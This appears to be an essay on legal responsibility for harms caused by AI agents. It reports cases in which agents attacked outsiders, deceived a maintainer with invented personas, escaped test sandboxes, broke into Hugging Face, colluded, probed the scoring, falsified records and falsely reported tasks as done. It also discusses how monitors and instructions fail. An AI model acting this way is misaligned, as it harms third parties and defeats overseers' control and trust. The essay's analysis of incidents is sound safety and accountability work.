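Developers fully control whether to release a model, and almost fully control which safeguards they switch on and how carefully they isolate their tests. They can make a known fault much rarer, often within months. They are much worse at finding faults before the situation that reveals them arises. Once the model is running, only a safeguard that blocks the action or a person who steps in can prevent a particular harmful act.

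So premise 2 may well be true of the deletion of one hotel's records, even though the developer has considerable control over how often its model deletes records. If the developer knew of the fault and could easily have made it rarer, it is fair to blame the developer for the extra risk. If the developer had looked hard for such faults and missed this one, it is in much the same position as the careful travel firm.

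A forecast would test a developer's control over its model better than the developer's own tests, where a low rate of violations would not show that it has enough control. Before release, the developer would state how often the model will exceed its limits in ordinary use, including on kinds of tasks not used in training or testing. Outside evaluators would then compare the forecast with several months of real use. They would have access to the logs, and the company could not veto what they publish. They would also check that the model behaves much the same whether or not the situation looks like a test.

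The observed rate would have to be low enough for the potential harm. Even if the test conditions matched ordinary use, 3.1% would be far too high for an agent that can delete a hotel's records, though it might be acceptable for one that only drafts emails for a person to check. The forecast would also have to be right for several models in a row, since one success could be luck, as it may have been when the internal research model stopped. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 would have failed this test, because the records of its actual runs, not the audits, revealed the problem.

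## How far deployers and users can steer a model they did not train

A travel firm that licenses a model can't retrain it and seldom knows what the developer rewarded in training. But the firm chooses which model to license, what instructions to give it, what it can access, how closely to watch it and when to switch it off. If any of these choices could have saved the hotel's records, someone in the chain had control, contrary to premise 2.

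### Which controls need the model's cooperation

An instruction such as "never delete a hotel's records" reaches the model as text, along with everything else it reads. It affects what the model does only as far as training has taught the model to follow instructions.

Permissions restrict an agent even if it ignores every instruction. For example, a connection that allows only new bookings blocks deletions. The agent may still find another way in, as the booking agent did with the stray password.

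A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning is reliable only if that reasoning is honest, while a monitor that watches network traffic doesn't depend on what the model writes. Shutdown works on any model if the firm can cut off its server or revoke its passwords, and if someone notices the problem in time. Typing "stop" to the agent is an instruction like any other, so it works only if the model follows it.

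When a firm chooses a model, it also chooses how closely the model will follow its instructions. It can choose well only if someone has tested the models on work similar to its own.

Users usually have much less control. The customer who wants a room can word the request carefully, but can't see what the agent has access to. Blaming the customer would make them another of Elish's moral crumple zones. People who run agents on their own computers, like MJ Rathbun's owner, are both deployers and users, and have nearly all of these means of steering the model.

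### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Few deployers know more about dangerous models than AISI, whose job is to test AI companies' models. In July 2026, it was measuring how well these models could carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations.

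Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it and then tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

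Another agent posted public messages offering to work with any agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found that no harm resulted, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to causing it and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training.

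In some runs, the written task mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the challenge seemed to have no permitted solution. The instruction was still clear, but XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten runs with this mistake. The mistake doesn't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

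Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI learned of it on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. But XenoSpectrum reports that the worst run stopped because the model used up its allowance of text, so the shutdown apparently did not end that attack.

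Willison (2026), the programmer who had summarized the attack on Shambaugh, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". His wording attributes the agents' acts to the deployer, much as data protection law does.

### What Mythos 5 did when told its target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it was mistaken, the deployer might have been able to stop it by giving it better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*.

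An agent on a long task produces more text than the model can process at once, so its software periodically replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each level for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the agent could not reach anyone real.

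They also asked the model, at the same point, whether the attack was within the limits of the test and whether it would harm a real person. Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But when it went back to the task, it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 continuations with the full 16 clarifications.

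The researchers then told the model not to attack, in a section they added to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 continuations.

The 16 facts made no difference, while one order cut the rate from 100% to 12%. A travel firm should therefore state its prohibitions outright rather than expect the agent to infer them from background information. But 12% is still high for an explicit order, and with only 25 continuations the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that deployers would normally put such limits in the agent's main instructions, which a model may give more weight than a summary. However, the researchers knew exactly which act to forbid, while a deployer writing rules in advance has to guess.

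Mythos 5 did worst in this experiment, but five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the mismatch was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A deployer therefore can't find out how an agent will behave by asking it about the rules.

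Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Another was that the challenge had to be solvable, so the only route the model had found must be the intended one. It sometimes cited the date as evidence because it was 2026, although that was the actual year. The researchers cataloged 15 such arguments, all of which favored continuing.

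They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They can't confirm this because they don't have the details of Anthropic's training. If they are right, a deployer that explains its situation more fully gives such a model more details it can use to justify finishing the task. A short prohibition, such as the DO NOT ATTACK section, gives it fewer.

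### Choosing a different model

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge had a clearly permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also looked at why some models didn't try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
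|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
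| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The choice of model made an enormous difference, and deployers make that choice themselves. But a deployer would have had trouble choosing well in July. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had called its behavior in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 went through with an attack more than seven times as often. (The real gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in about three quarters of its runs.)

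A deployer also cannot simply pick the latest model. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra did much worse than the two earlier OpenAI models. AISI tested Astra before its public release and published the findings in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The finding is harder to interpret than the others because Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

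GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead.

### Why the newer Claude models did better

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, the same day AISI published its own analysis. It covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight less serious runs. This appears to conflict with AISI's statement in August that no agent had attacked its systems, unless AISI counted this computer as part of the challenge.

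Anthropic considered the worst run about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. But it thought the model had strayed somewhat less far in the worst run, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

Anthropic thinks better training may partly explain why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. AISI won't attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models flagged a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

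If the newer model did better only because it suspected a test, the improvement may vanish when a travel firm upgrades and has the agent book hotel rooms. The firm should therefore err toward giving the agent too little access, even though it will lose a few bookings, because an agent with too much access could destroy a hotel's records.

### How often models break a deployer's rules

Anthropic has also measured how often models cheat when told not to, according to *Section 4a*, part of a set of outside notes on its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The models were operating a computer through its screen, with instructions not to "hack", which presumably means using a forbidden shortcut to finish the task. Opus 4.6 did so anyway in 31.6% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 20.6%, compared with 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

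Another page of the notes, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, gives results from a test of destructive actions on live systems. Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Mythos Preview 0.8%.

These results make the PocketOS incident look less like a freak accident. The agent that broke the company's safety rules was running on Opus 4.6. The tests put models in tempting situations, so they don't show how often models break rules in everyday work. But they suggest that a firm using Opus 4.6 should have expected its rules to fail sometimes.

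Even a low failure rate adds up. If tempting situations are independent, an agent with Opus 4.6's rate has about an even chance of breaking a rule at least once in eight such situations, while one with Mythos Preview's rate reaches the same chance after 87. The better model will probably go longer before breaking a rule, but if a firm runs an agent for years and relies only on instructions, the agent will probably violate them at some point.

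Mythos Preview did best on both of these tests, but Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, had the worst record in AISI's testing. A deployer that chose Mythos 5 because of its predecessor's results would have found that it behaved worse than expected.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

A deployer's instructions also have to compete with other people's. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with published weights, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and talked to people on a chat server its owner shared with others.

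The agents in the experiment could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Ordinary owners may grant permissions nearly as broad without meaning to. According to Shapira and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all of the computer's files, passwords and services.

The researchers document eleven failures. In one, an agent got into a conflict with someone other than its owner over keeping information confidential. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. This left the owner's agent without email and may not have made the information any safer.

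The agent did more damage here because it lacked a tool for deleting single messages, which might have let it leave the rest of its email working. A deployer that wants to limit an agent shouldn't just remove its precise tools and leave it able to run any command, because the agent may then use that ability for a job that needed a precise tool.

Other agents followed instructions from people with no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or were deceived by someone impersonating their owner. Some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, which would have misled an owner who relied on those reports. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating the name an agent sees in a chat as proof of who is speaking. An owner who writes excellent instructions can still lose control of the agent to a convincing stranger who messages it later.

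The agents didn't always give in. They refused to help fake an email's sender and rejected an attempt at manipulation. The study doesn't show how common the failures are, because it was designed to find problems, and one example is enough to show that a problem exists.

Shapira and colleagues call the developer the "provider" and whoever sets up the agent its "owner". They think agents can carry out parts of a task but can't reliably recognize when it exceeds their abilities and they should hand over to their owner. So an owner can't rely on the agent to ask for help. The researchers reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions, but they consider it unresolved which people should answer for damage an agent causes.

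In the email case, the owner seems the best candidate to hold accountable. A non-owner started the trouble and the provider had trained a model with poor judgment, but the owner could have required proof of identity before the agent followed instructions that changed its setup. That check would have worked even with the same model. But an ordinary owner may not know it is needed. Even Shapira and colleagues, who are experts, found setup messy and prone to failure.

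### Each party relied on the other

AISI gave no instruction against attacking outsiders because it relied on the developers' alignment training. In its own four incidents, Anthropic relied on a partner's test environments being sealed off, but they were misconfigured. Anthropic has contrasted that mistake with AISI's deliberate choice to connect its agents. In both cases, though, one party let its own protection lapse and relied on another's, which was inadequate.

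After AISI disclosed its incident, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This concerned the evaluator's job, although Anthropic later investigated its model. AISI listed its own failings, then spent much of the October report on the model's. Neither is wrong, since either a sealed environment or a better-behaved model would have protected the maintainer.

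When the people who train a model and the people who set up its environment rely on each other to prevent harm, both can become less careful. Suppose the model attempts a harmful act in one run in 100, and the environment fails to block such an act one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs in one run in 10,000. If each party relaxes because it trusts the other, and both rates rise to one in 10, harm occurs in one run in 100, which is a hundred times as often.

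AISI's test environment was designed to let everything through, so the only protection left on AISI's side was the model's restraint. Mythos 5 did not restrain itself enough in nine of 43 runs.

AISI had reason to doubt that restraint. Anthropic had warned in its system card that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. On July 22, three days before the incident began, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models AISI had tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most denied it when asked. Cheating on a task is much milder than attacking a stranger, but it is still evidence that alignment training doesn't reliably keep models within the rules of a test. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider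 as models became more capable.

A travel firm may be able to control its own agent even though AISI, which knows more about models, couldn't control these agents. AISI had a harder job because it needed realistic attacks and unfiltered models to learn what it wanted to know. A travel firm needs neither. It can leave the developer's filters on and let its agent reach only a list of hotels, which is far less dangerous than the access AISI needed.

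The more serious problem for the travel firm is that it may never learn what the developer relies on it to do. The developer may assume that its customers will keep stray passwords away from the agent, while those customers assume that a well-trained model wouldn't use them. If the developer wrote its assumption into the license, the firm could at least judge whether it could comply.

### Failures of steering and unused controls

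After an incident like these, the claim that nobody could control the agent may mean that the agent got past controls the deployer had used properly, or that it disobeyed its instructions while a control that would have stopped it was not used. The second kind of failure is much easier to trace to someone's choice.

Steering did fail in AISI's case, since Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in most of the runs that prohibited it. But fine-grained network controls would have worked, and AISI's report says it already used them in all its other evaluations. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, and by October 1 it could resume most of its work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. If AISI could make these changes within two months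 of the incident, it could presumably have made them before, though they would have taken time and made the tests less realistic.

In its October summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) similarly concludes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI's staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in its cybersecurity tests.

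PocketOS is also a mixed case. The agent broke the company's rules, so steering failed, but the company could have removed the stray access token. The cloud platform, however, decided whether to ask for confirmation before deleting a storage volume, and it did not ask. When a deployer lacks a control because another firm in the chain never offered it, that firm bears some of the responsibility.

When MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, the agent did roughly what its owner's instructions pointed it toward, so the attack was hardly a failure of steering. Anthropic, though, cites it as a real-world warning sign of what it calls "agentic misalignment", which suggests that the fault lay in the model.

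The careful travel firm is the clearest case of a failure of steering alone. Its agent got in through a flaw nobody knew about.

This distinction shifts over time, because what counts as an unused control depends on what deployers know. In 2024, a firm that relied on a written rule could say that it had told the agent what not to do and that the agent disobeyed. Firms now know, or ought to know, that models sometimes break explicit rules, so a firm that relies on the rule alone when it could easily have blocked the act has chosen to leave a control unused.

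Permissions can't prevent every harm, however, because the access an agent needs for its job is sometimes the same access it needs to do harm. A booking agent that changes customers' trips has to be able to cancel reservations, so it can also cancel the wrong ones. The travel firm can arrange a cap on cancellations if it doesn't want a clerk to approve each one. If the hotel's system accepts no more than ten cancellations an hour from the firm, an agent that ignores every instruction can still ruin a few guests' holidays, but it would need weeks to cancel a season's bookings, and somebody at the hotel would probably notice on the first day.

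## Whether the harms could have been foreseen and stopped

A travel firm will ask for a cap on cancellations only if it expects its agent to cancel the wrong bookings. Whether it should expect this depends on how one describes the accident. As with John and the treadmill, the harm looks unforeseeable when described narrowly and predictable when described broadly. People who see a responsibility gap tend to use the narrow description and people who deny the gap tend to use the broad one, so they can disagree about premise 2 even when they agree on every fact of the case.

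### The burn and the explosion

In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a break, leaving an open manhole under a canvas shelter surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took one of the lamps inside. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vapor exploded, and the younger boy, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, but nobody expected an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the Post Office liable anyway. The risk of burns made it careless to leave the lamps unattended, and it did not matter that this burn happened in a surprising way. If a gas that nobody knew about had poisoned the boy, the Post Office would probably have had a good defense.

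The rule leaves courts to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects that people injured by AI agents will describe the risk in general terms, while developers will point to the exact chain of events. The hotel would say that an agent destroyed data it could reach. The travel firm would cite the error message, the forgotten password and the agent's odd attempt to fix the error.

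According to Abungu, Weil and Herbosch think it should be enough that the general risk or category of harm was foreseeable. Other scholars he cites warn that it is unclear how courts will decide, so two judges could reach opposite results about the same accident.

### Errors that a user cannot spot

Everybody can foresee that an AI system will make some mistakes, but many users can't foresee a particular one, as Selbst (2020) explains in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*. He mostly discusses advisory tools, such as software that recommends treatments to a doctor. The tool is useful because it finds patterns that doctors miss, but for the same reason the doctor often can't tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one. She knows that some of its recommendations will harm patients, but not which ones. Selbst calls such errors "functionally unforeseeable", even though injury from the wrong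 treatment is a familiar kind of harm.

A court could hold the doctor liable for all of the tool's errors, which would in effect be strict liability, or it could excuse her if her decision to use the tool was reasonable. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability, and he worries that injured patients will regularly lose.

Tools that show how they reach their conclusions would help in some cases. One model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital's records, probably because people with asthma notice breathing problems early and get emergency treatment. A doctor who could see this pattern would know not to send asthma patients home. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, she would not have known whether to believe it.

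The argument is less convincing for the travel firm. The doctor has to judge each recommendation, but the firm can block deletions without knowing which booking will go wrong. The argument would apply much better to an agent that sets room prices, because a bad price can look just like a clever one.

Selbst also distinguishes two ways a machine can surprise people. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake. The move was unpredictable, but it was still a move in a game of Go. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been a different sort of surprise. Selbst thought in 2020 that tools built for one purpose would not do things like that, and that more general systems were many years away. He added that knowing a system could do anything at all might "paradoxically increase the range of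 what is considered foreseeable".

### Looking for fault in the whole system

Fraser and Suzor (2025) address such difficulties in *Locating fault for AI harms* with a systems theory of foreseeability, reasonable care and causal responsibility. The theory draws on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system, including its people and procedures, within safe limits. Practitioners ask which limit should have held, who was supposed to enforce it, and whether that person had the information to do so.

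In the hospital example, this approach would cover more than the doctor's decision about one patient. The hospital could have tested the tool on its own past cases, recorded the tool's errors and given doctors time to question it. None of this requires anyone to foresee a particular mistake. Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, similarly calls on people to update their "mental models of responsibility and fault" so that existing laws can apply to AI.

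With hindsight, an investigator can nearly always think of a control that would have prevented an accident. If the absence of that control is enough to establish fault, negligence becomes strict liability again. Fault therefore has to depend on which controls a reasonable organization would have had before the accident, given what its people knew or should have found out.

Abungu reaches a similar result. He argues that agents are unpredictable because developers choose to trade interpretability and direct control for performance, and that it would be unfair to let developers use this unpredictability as a defense. He proposes that courts accept as a general rule that agents can foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury.

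His proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the hotel. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a company's computers would presumably qualify.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a good test of these ideas because the company has published a detailed account of what its staff knew and when. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents taking the test reached the internet through flaws in a shared software service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, using exposed passwords and weaknesses in its systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI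 never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come from that account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through the shared service. Around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run that are using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
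| July 5 | After the service crashes, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| July 7 | With the known flaws blocked and the service rebuilt, cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt service. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, run their own code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. |
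| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert about OpenAI's internal systems leads responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

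Hugging Face had cut off the attackers by July 13, a week before OpenAI worked out who they were.

### What would have caught it

OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have caught the attack, but it could not have run the test with all of them on. Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the models' work on the test as unsafe, but they would presumably also have flagged honest attempts, since the test consists of hacking.

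Two other safeguards would have interfered less. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, gives models standard instructions that encourage them to stay within bounds. When OpenAI reran the test with these instructions and Codex's usual software, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been. Codex can also have a second model review risky actions before they happen, and OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Both results are preliminary, but neither safeguard seems likely to spoil a measurement of hacking skill, because a model can use its full skill against a permitted target without attacking anything else.

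OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning since the incident. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Even making each agent a hundred times less likely to get out may not be enough in a test this large. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out. The chance that none does is 0.999^20,000, or about two in a billion. If better instructions cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one gets out. Agents that can leave each other messages pose a greater risk, because one that finds a way out can pass it on to the rest.

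### What the outside reviewers found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in the attack because they thought it would be useful to the group, even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

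Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's report describes them as trying to steal the solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. They then investigated the scoring in case the scoring software read their records and disqualified them. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

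They also looked for ways to falsify their records. About 7% of the records the reviewers examined contained false entries, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the discrepancy matters because monitoring depends on accurate records.

The review makes no finding about how well OpenAI responded. By agreement, it left out OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and plans. It also left out the earlier episodes in training, although these bear directly on what the company could have foreseen. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, but the reviewers say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

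The Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt that started the agents on their task, any computer code, and the real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's account did include some code. The prompt is the most important omission. A court would want to know whether OpenAI told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since that instruction would have taken almost no effort to give.

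### Who could know

OpenAI trained these agents, deployed them and set their task, so any ignorance on its part came from within the company, not from another firm in the chain withholding information.

In July an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive used the same word. One of the outside investigators titled her essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They have a point, because nobody could have been expected to predict that hundreds of agents would organize an attack on another company to get around a check that did not exist.

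But as with the explosion in the Edinburgh manhole, the kind of harm was foreseeable, since an agent could be expected to get out of its test and into somebody else's computers. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that researchers had been warning about AI incidents for years. General warnings are weak evidence because they suggest few precautions, but OpenAI's staff had much stronger evidence. By July 5, they had seen agents reach the internet without permission, use the shared service to move through the network, and take control of that service. OpenAI's logs also recorded agents using strangers' exposed Hugging Face passwords in May, although the company seems to have discovered this only during its investigation.

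OpenAI says that when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. This supports Fraser and Suzor's approach. An investigator who looked only at the on-call staff might see their advice on June 27 as an understandable mistake, since they may never have heard what the internal team saw in May. The larger fault was that OpenAI had no reliable way to get such news to the people who could act on it. The company has since announced rules for when staff must report misbehavior by models, and to whom.

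Selbst's argument does not help OpenAI much. The doctor in that argument cannot recognize a bad recommendation, whereas OpenAI's responders understood what the agents were doing on June 27 but misjudged how serious it was.

### Who could change the behavior

Only OpenAI could retrain the models, and its training had made their behavior worse. The research model's training was meant to make it persistent and good at working with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating and attempts to break out of the assigned environment had increased during training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

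*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on why an AI system failed, which would require developers to track where its behavior came from. Such a rule would count against OpenAI, because it has traced part of the failure to its own rewards. OpenAI can fairly say that it learned this only afterwards, by searching millions of records with improved methods, but the records already existed and only OpenAI could have searched them.

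OpenAI could also have removed the exercises that looked impossible from the test, which would have taken away much of the reason to cheat without retraining a model. The people who built the test had said that some exercises might be impossible, and its 898 exercises include 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

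### Who could stop it

On July 19, responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They could presumably have acted as quickly on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Stopping the run that day would not have been enough, though, because OpenAI did interrupt its tests in early July and the break-in happened anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the advice from June 27 a prominent place, but the worse decision was to resume testing on July 7. Responders had found two days earlier that agents had taken over the service, and OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and kept relying on the same software. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

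OpenAI did not know about the flaws that the agents used next. It could still have guarded against them by cutting the test machines off from anything connected to the internet until it understood what had happened, which is roughly what it did on July 20. Doing so earlier would have delayed some of its research.

Hugging Face could do little until the attack began, because it had no say in the test and no way to halt the agents at their source. A court might still reduce the damages Hugging Face could recover, because the company could have fixed the weaknesses in its systems sooner and some of its users had left their passwords exposed. JFrog, which makes the shared service, did not know about the flaws.

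By July 5 one company had both the knowledge and the control, so premise 2 is false of this incident on a reasonably broad reading of "relevant" knowledge. It is less certain whether the company owes Hugging Face damages, because the harm was not physical and American courts often limit claims for purely economic loss.

OpenAI is answering to several parties in the meantime, none of which has yet decided whether it was at fault. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, and Axios reported that other states had asked it to preserve documents. European officials are also looking into the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and to contribute $100 million of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

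### What later firms can still call unforeseeable

In negligence cases, courts judge a defendant by what a reasonable person in its position would have known, so after one firm has a new kind of accident, the next will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one. Selbst hoped that courts would learn in this way which AI errors people should guard against, but he doubted that they would, because AI companies keep so much secret that outsiders rarely find out how their systems fail.

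People outside the AI companies learned a lot about such incidents in 2026. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems in testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. OpenAI's disclosure came four days before AISI's agents began attacking outsiders on July 25, which left little time to redesign a test but enough to disconnect it from the internet.

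By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests. A developer that runs a similar test today can hardly call an escape unforeseeable. It has to show that it took the known precautions, such as keeping agents apart, removing impossible exercises, and having someone on duty who can stop the run and knows when to.

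The travel firm has less to learn from the incident than a developer does. OpenAI's agents had their safeguards off and far more time to work than customers' agents get, so their behavior is a poor guide to what one booking agent will do. But a booking agent that cannot finish a task in the intended way may look for another way too, so the firm should let its agent report that a booking is impossible.

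The case of the careful travel firm is harder. In 2024 it could have said that no one expected a booking agent to find an unknown flaw, but OpenAI's agents have since found several. As models with such skills become widely available, firms will have to assume that an agent may get past any single barrier, and courts will expect a second one. Even so, a harm can be foreseeable without anyone being negligent. If the agent got past the second barrier too, the hotel would still have to name a further precaution that was worth its cost.

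Publishing an incident also creates evidence against whoever publishes it. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts already admit a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew or could have foreseen. Keeping quiet protects a company as long as nobody finds out, and lets other firms say truthfully that they had no warning. Wijk and colleagues had a related worry, that a harsh review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They say it affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, but not their conclusions. A legal duty to report serious incidents would weaken the incentive to keep quiet, because reporting would no longer put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. It would also give courts a date from which every firm in the industry should have known of the risk.

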